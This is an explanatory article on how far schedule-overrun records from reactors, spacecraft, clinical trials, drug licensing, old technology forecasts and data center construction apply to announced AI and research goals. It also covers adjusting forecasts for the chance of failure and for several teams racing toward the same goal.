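The corrected dates for OpenAI's automated researcher hold only if OpenAI can build one. The slip factors behind those dates come mostly from reactors and spacecraft, whose builders had good reason to think the finished machine would work. Nobody has that assurance in open-ended research, so a forecaster has to decide how far the records apply.

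### The case for using project records

Researchers, like builders, take the inside view, and research runs into more unforeseen problems than road building does. The psychology students who finished their theses about three weeks late were doing small-scale research.

The incentives are also similar. A laboratory director seeking a grant gains from promising an early date, just as a local government does when it wants money for a tunnel. Exaggeration may even be easier in research. An engineer can warn a ministry that no tunnel of that length has ever taken less than six years, but an investor considering an entirely new machine has no such comparison.

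Projects also slip more when their technology is less mature, as the NASA programs showed, and most research starts at an even earlier stage than those programs. Unless the trend reverses at those earlier stages, research should slip more than any project on record. On this view, the nuclear median of 40% is a minimum for research.

### The case against

A research goal often has no fixed scope. A company that sets out to build a household robot may end up with one that only folds laundry. The slip factor is low if the company calls that a success and high if it keeps working. A ministry that orders a bridge has much less room to redefine its goal.

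Research also has no approved baseline. The nuclear and NASA records count from a formal decision to go ahead, but a research goal may have only the date of the announcement, which can come before anyone has made a detailed plan.

The records also contain only projects that somebody thought feasible enough to fund. The nuclear forecast holds only if the new project is "no more and no less risky than past, similar, completed projects", according to *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*. Open-ended research carries a risk that builders of ordinary nuclear plants did not face, because the method a team is looking for may not exist.

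Finally, research can finish far ahead of schedule, because one good idea can replace years of planned work on a mathematical proof. A new idea can't remove the physical work of building a reactor, such as pouring concrete, and the nuclear project that finished furthest ahead of schedule took only 15% less time than planned. If research varies more than construction in both directions, the 40% is not a minimum after all.

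Project records are strong evidence of why people doing open-ended research tend to set early dates. They are much weaker evidence of how late the research will finish, because that depends on the work as well as the planners. The calculation can at least account for two differences between projects and research, the chance of failure and the number of teams trying.

### When the goal may never be reached

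A record of finished projects gives the chance that a project finishes by a given date, assuming it finishes at all. To get the overall chance, a forecaster multiplies that figure by the chance that the project ever reaches its goal.

If there is a 30% chance that the technology never arrives, the chance of arrival by the P50 date falls from 50% to 0.7 × 50% = 35%, and by the P80 date from 80% to 0.7 × 80% = 56%. The next table repeats this for other chances of failure and uses the nuclear record to find the overrun that gives an even chance of arrival.

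| Chance the goal is never reached | Chance of arrival by the P50 date | Chance of arrival by the P80 date | Overrun that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 10% | 45% | 72% | 60% |
| 30% | 35% | 56% | 88% |
| 40% | 30% | 48% | about 120% |

If a technology promised in five years has a 30% chance of failure, it has an even chance of arriving within 9.4 years, instead of the seven years expected with no risk of failure. Its chance of having arrived never reaches 80%, because its total chance of success is only 70%. If the chance of failure is above 50%, there is no median arrival date, and the forecaster should instead report the chance of success by several dates.

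A missed date also raises the estimated chance of failure. If the five-year technology hasn't arrived after seven years, it will either arrive later (originally a 35% chance) or never arrive (30%). The chance that it never will is now 30 ÷ 65, or 46%. If it still hasn't arrived after 10.2 years, the P80 date, that chance is 68%. A missed date for a reactor under construction mostly means it will finish later, but in research it is also evidence that the goal can't be achieved.

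The forecaster has to get the 30% from another source. It is usually the least certain number in the forecast and can matter more than whether the slip factor is 1.4 or 1.8.

### When several teams race

A listener often wants to know when anyone will have a technology, rather than when a particular company will. Suppose five teams promise it on the same date, and each has the nuclear distribution of overruns, independently of the others. If a share *F* of projects finish by a given date, the chance that at least one of the five has finished is:

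1 − (1 − *F*)⁵

This reaches 50% when *F* is about 0.13. In the nuclear record, the overrun is 2% at P10 and 15% at P15, so the 13th percentile is about 10%. The first team to finish therefore has a median overrun of about 10% instead of 40%, and its P80 overrun is about 31% instead of 104%. For a technology promised in ten years, the P50 is 11 years instead of 14, and the P80 is about 13 years instead of 20.

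The race is a reason to expect the technology sooner, but each team still has a median overrun of 40%, so any one company's promise is no more reliable.

Real teams also share obstacles. They may buy chips from the same supplier, wait for the same power lines or need the same discovery. If one such obstacle determines when all five finish, having five teams doesn't help, and the median overrun is 40% again. If this has an even chance of happening and the teams are otherwise independent, the median overrun of the first to finish is about 27%.

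Shared obstacles matter even more for the chance that every team fails. If each of five teams has an independent 30% chance of never succeeding, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If they fail only when the goal is impossible with any known method, the chance that all five fail is still 30%. Competing AI companies that train similar models on similar chips are probably somewhere in between, so a forecast that counts them as independent attempts would understate the chance that all of them fail.

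### Planned and actual dates in medicine

Clinical trials are closer to open-ended research than reactor projects are, and their organizers publish a planned end date in advance. Shadbolt, Naufal and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment*, compared the planned and actual durations of 2,542 randomized trials in surgery. They took the original plans from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that keeps old versions of each entry. The organizers registered the trials between 2010 and 2014, and the researchers checked the outcomes in October 2021, so even slow trials had years to finish.

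| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on time | 519 | 20.4% |
| Completed late | 1,260 | 49.6% |
| Discontinued | 546 | 21.5% |
| Still running after the planned end | 217 | 8.5% |

The trials that finished late took a median of 66.7% longer than planned. Across all completed trials, including those that finished on time, the median overrun was roughly 35% and the P80 was roughly 125%. The nuclear figures are 40% and 104%, surprisingly close for such different work.

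About 21% of the trials had stopped for good and another 9% were still running, so 30% had not finished. Of all 2,542 trials, including the unfinished ones, half had finished by an overrun of roughly 90%, close to the 88% in the table above for nuclear projects with a 30% chance of failure. The match is partly luck, and some of the trials still running may yet finish, but the result supports adjusting for failure in this way.

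Organizers were slow to give up on failing trials. The discontinued trials typically stopped slightly after their planned end date, even though they had enrolled a median of seven participants against a median target of 90. Someone checking on the planned end date would often have mistaken a failed trial for a late one. Organizers also reduced the scope of about a third of the completed trials, which enrolled fewer participants than planned.

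The share of trials that finished on time was 20% both with and without company sponsorship. But among late trials, the median delay was 49% for those sponsored by companies and 72% for the others.

Applied Clinical Trials' *Are Phase III Clinical Trials Really Consistently Behind Schedule?* (2016) found a much better record among company-run trials that tested drugs in large groups of patients. Two-thirds of the 1,787 trials finished within 10% of the original estimate. But the sample includes only trials that started in 2008 or later and finished by 2013. A two-year trial that began in January 2011 could overrun by about 50% at most and still be included. The sample leaves out trials with longer delays and those that never finished, so the true share must be lower than two-thirds, though the study doesn't show by how much.

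The same study found that companies estimated more accurately as they gained experience in one field of medicine, up to about 30 trials. This suggests that first attempts at a new technology might slip more than these trials did, because nobody has run 30 similar programs.

Drug companies' predictions of licensing dates are more like a technology leader's announcement, because the company has to finish the research and then satisfy a regulator. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) covers 123 drugs that European regulators licensed between 2009 and 2013. The companies had given their expected dates to a British body that helps the health service prepare for new treatments. Of 108 predicted licensing dates, 26 were right to within a month, 59 were too early and 23 too late.

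Just over half of the dates were too early, so the median delay was probably only a couple of months. The early predictions for new drugs were wrong by an average of 10 months. Companies gave these dates privately, so a wish for publicity is unlikely to explain the errors.

Predictions made further ahead seemed less accurate. Of the 45 that companies made more than two years before the licence, 30 gave a date that was too early and only nine were accurate. Part of this pattern arises because Doos and colleagues grouped the predictions by counting back from the actual licence. If a company expects a licence in 18 months and gets it in 30, the delay puts its prediction in the group made more than two years ahead.

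The consultancy Strategy& reports larger delays, with new drugs launching an average of 19 months after their target dates over two decades. Strategy& sells advice on avoiding such delays. It also doesn't give the planned durations, which are needed to calculate a slip factor.

Both drug records include only drugs that reached the market. The trial records include abandoned trials, but a trial can finish on time and show that the treatment doesn't work. The medical records therefore support using slip factors for planned tests and late-stage development. They are much weaker evidence about when somebody will find a cure for a disease nobody yet knows how to treat.

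### Scoring old technology forecasts

Forecasts of entire technologies resemble open-ended research more closely than project records do, because they include many technologies that never arrived. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked predictions from 16 documents that forecast at least ten years ahead, most of them published between the 1960s and the 1990s. Her team extracted 761 forecasts specific enough to check and established the outcomes of 435.

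A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time. An event predicted for ten years ahead had to happen in seven to thirteen years, a slip factor of 0.7 to 1.3. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses.

Only about 27% of the nuclear projects would have passed the same test, so on this measure technology forecasts made decades ahead were no less accurate than reactor schedules. But nearly all the reactors outside the range were late, and builders eventually finished them all, while the failed technology forecasts included events that came early and events that never happened.

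Mullins found that forecasts in all fields combined were equally likely to be too early or too late, but she measured timing only for events that happened. Technologies could therefore still usually take longer than predicted. Suppose ten forecasters each predict a different invention for 2000. Three arrive in 1995, three in 2005 and four never arrive. The average timing error for the six that arrived is zero, although seven of the ten inventions did not exist in 2000.

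This effect could be large in her study. After she removed outliers, 423 forecasts remained, and only 236 of them had an event date to compare with the prediction. For 39 of the 58 forecasts based on expert opinion, or two-thirds, the study found no date at which the prediction came true. The other 19 events happened an average of six years earlier than predicted, which on its own might suggest that experts are too cautious.

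Vague wording also made the forecasts hard to score. A 1964 study predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka already existed by 1942. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that old forecasts are difficult to learn much from, partly because they are often too imprecise to judge. He had commissioned Mullins's study, so his doubts are worth taking seriously.

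Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, against 16% for those based on expert opinion. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 study, so this gap may partly reflect one unusually poor document. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested nine characteristics and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect.

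Delays may also depend on the field. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half arrived on time, but that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. This is only one list, but it is a reason not to be equally pessimistic about every technology.

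### AI forecasts that were too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events in several fields. Some were experts and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. By the time the institute scored the first results, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI.

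| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected slower progress. All four surprises were in the same direction, but as evidence they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones, because advances in the same kind of language model contributed to all of them.

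The same groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Assuming that everything takes longer than expected would have improved their climate forecasts but made their AI forecasts worse.

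One possible explanation is that the climate goals required companies to finance and build plants, while the AI goals required a model to pass a test. That would fit the project records, which mostly cover physical construction. Two climate questions and four AI questions are too few to establish this explanation.

The forecasters were outsiders with no product to sell or deadline to meet, so these results don't show that AI companies announce dates that are too late. OpenAI's research intern, which arrived on time by the company's own measure, is more relevant to company dates, but it is a single case.

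The results show that a forecaster should always check who set a date before applying a slip factor to it. Suppose an outsider in July 2022 had predicted Olympiad gold in July 2030. Gold came after three years instead of eight, a slip factor of less than 0.4. Multiplying the eight years by 1.4 would have moved the forecast to September 2033, even further from the actual date.

Where progress can be measured numerically, extending the trend is a good check. The individual forecasters in the institute's study failed to beat either of two simple calculations, one that continued the current trend and one that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. A trend can give a date for reaching a test score, but not for reaching a goal that nobody knows how to measure.

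### Data centers and their power supply

AI companies also need data centers and enough electricity to run them. These are ordinary projects, with contractors, permits and opening dates, so slip factors apply directly. The best-known figures come from Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that tracks 777 large data centers announced since 2024. It found that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 was late and that developers of another 10% of projects had postponed their opening dates. Semafor reports that 110 projects were due that year and applies the 26% to projects instead of capacity.

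If the two groups don't overlap, about 36% of the projects slipped. That is better than most transport and power records, where more than half of projects are late. But Sightline Climate doesn't give the length of the delays, so we can't calculate a P80 from its figures.

Olivia Wang, an analyst at the firm, told Latitude Media that developers had probably planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before demand for AI surged and caused shortages of labor and equipment. Dates from 2026 should be more realistic if developers have now allowed for those shortages. Their plans to open nearly three times as much capacity in 2026 as they had built in 2025 suggest that they may not have.

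Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that as many as half of the data center projects planned worldwide for 2026 could be late. About 16 gigawatts of capacity was due that year, but only 5 gigawatts was under construction in February, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. On these figures, the other 11 gigawatts, more than two-thirds of the total, would all be late. The forecast of up to half therefore implies that some developers build faster than usual or that the count of construction sites is incomplete.

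Critics think the count is badly incomplete. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, say satellite images show more than 5 gigawatts under construction for just two of the largest cloud companies. They work at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data center forecasts. Over six months, its forecast for the capacity that large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for capacity that others build and rent out changed by less than 5%.

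Many of the missing gigawatts were probably never serious 2026 projects. One company announced a 5-gigawatt campus with the first part due in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of work. SemiAnalysis's stable forecast doesn't show that developers meet their announced dates, because SemiAnalysis had already replaced unrealistic dates with later ones. A developer could miss its announced date by two years without changing the forecast.

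Data from SynMax, a company that also checks construction by satellite, suggested that about 40% of US data centers due in 2026 risked missing their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied it. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, July 2026) reported that a firm called Currence expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late. Currence's report has the same figures as Sightline Climate's (777 data centers, 16 gigawatts due and 5 gigawatts under construction), so it isn't independent confirmation.

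A few projects have enough dates to calculate slip factors. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised a data center in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. The table uses estimates by Knuhtsen and colleagues, based on company statements and satellite images.

| Part of the New Jersey site | Promised | Delivered | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 megawatts | July 2025 | October 2025 | About 1.75 |
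| First 50 megawatts | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | About 1.75 |

The building went up quickly, but suppliers delivered some equipment late, and installing the cooling machinery took longer than building the shell. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States. Even so, it completed 50 megawatts in 10 or 11 months, making this another ambitious project that finished behind its own schedule but fast for the industry.

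Power supply can cause much longer delays. A campus for Oracle in New Mexico was supposed to start construction in late 2025 and be operating by late 2026. It needed its own gas-fired power, which required a new pipeline. State officials refused to let the pipeline cross state land, federal regulators opened a full review, and the developers replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029, which would be a slip factor of three to four. In June 2026 Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027.

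Patrizio reports that projects generating some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity. If these projects are late more often than the rest, the share of capacity that is late will be much higher than the share of projects that are late.

Some projects will never open, so a forecaster would need to separate cancellations from delays. Fortune (2026) cites a count that combines them: developers delayed or canceled at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 amid local opposition. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 90% of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction, and that analysts rated only 6% of those as highly likely to reach it. Of the projects announced in 2023, 149 had still not started.

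An announcement without permits, money or equipment therefore needs an allowance for failure, just as a research goal does. Once a developer has all three, the buildings in the British transport study are a reasonable guide. Their median overrun was 5%, and their P80 was 68%. An 18-month data center would take about 19 months at P50 and 30 months at P80.

Satellite images can improve on that. About half of the projects due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, roughly 18 months ahead, according to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026). At the same stage, in June 2026, much of the work due in the last quarter of 2027 still had no cleared land. SynMax also found that several projects with earlier dates were ahead of schedule, so a single slip factor for the whole industry would be wrong for many projects.

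### Which announced goals the records fit

How well the records fit depends more on what remains unknown than on whether a company calls the work research.

| Announced goal | Fit | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A data center with permits, money and equipment | Good | Use P50 and P80 slip factors for similar buildings, and check the power supply separately |
| A planned clinical trial | Good | Use the record of trials, including those that stopped |
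| A new machine whose main parts work in a laboratory | Partial | Use slip factors for immature technology, and multiply by the chance of success |
| An AI system that must do reliably what current systems do sometimes | Partial | Do the same, and compare the result with the trend in measured performance |
| A discovery that nobody knows how to make | None | Estimate the chance of success by several dates from other evidence |
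| An outside forecaster's date | None | Use that forecaster's own record |

Project records apply partly to OpenAI's automated researcher, because agents already complete some research tasks but nobody has shown that they can run a whole program. The records don't apply at all to a cure for a disease with no known mechanism. The 1.4 multiplier comes from reactors, whose builders knew how fission worked, so applying it to the time until a cure's announced date would give an answer that only looks precise.

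Many AI goals combine an ordinary project with research. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that AI companies will increase their computing power more slowly as they come to depend on new data centers and chip factories, which take longer to build than existing chips take to rent. Suppose a laboratory promises a new system in 30 months, allowing 18 months to build a data center and 12 for research once it opens. At the P80 for buildings, the data center alone takes 30 months, so there is a one-in-five chance that the research won't have started by the date the laboratory promised to finish it.

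The laboratory may be able to rent computers instead. Google, for example, agreed to rent 110,000 AI chips at a site in Mississippi for about $920 million a month, according to SynMax. If renting isn't possible, the forecaster can use the project records to correct the 18 months allotted to construction, but the 12 months of research need a separate estimate that allows for failure.
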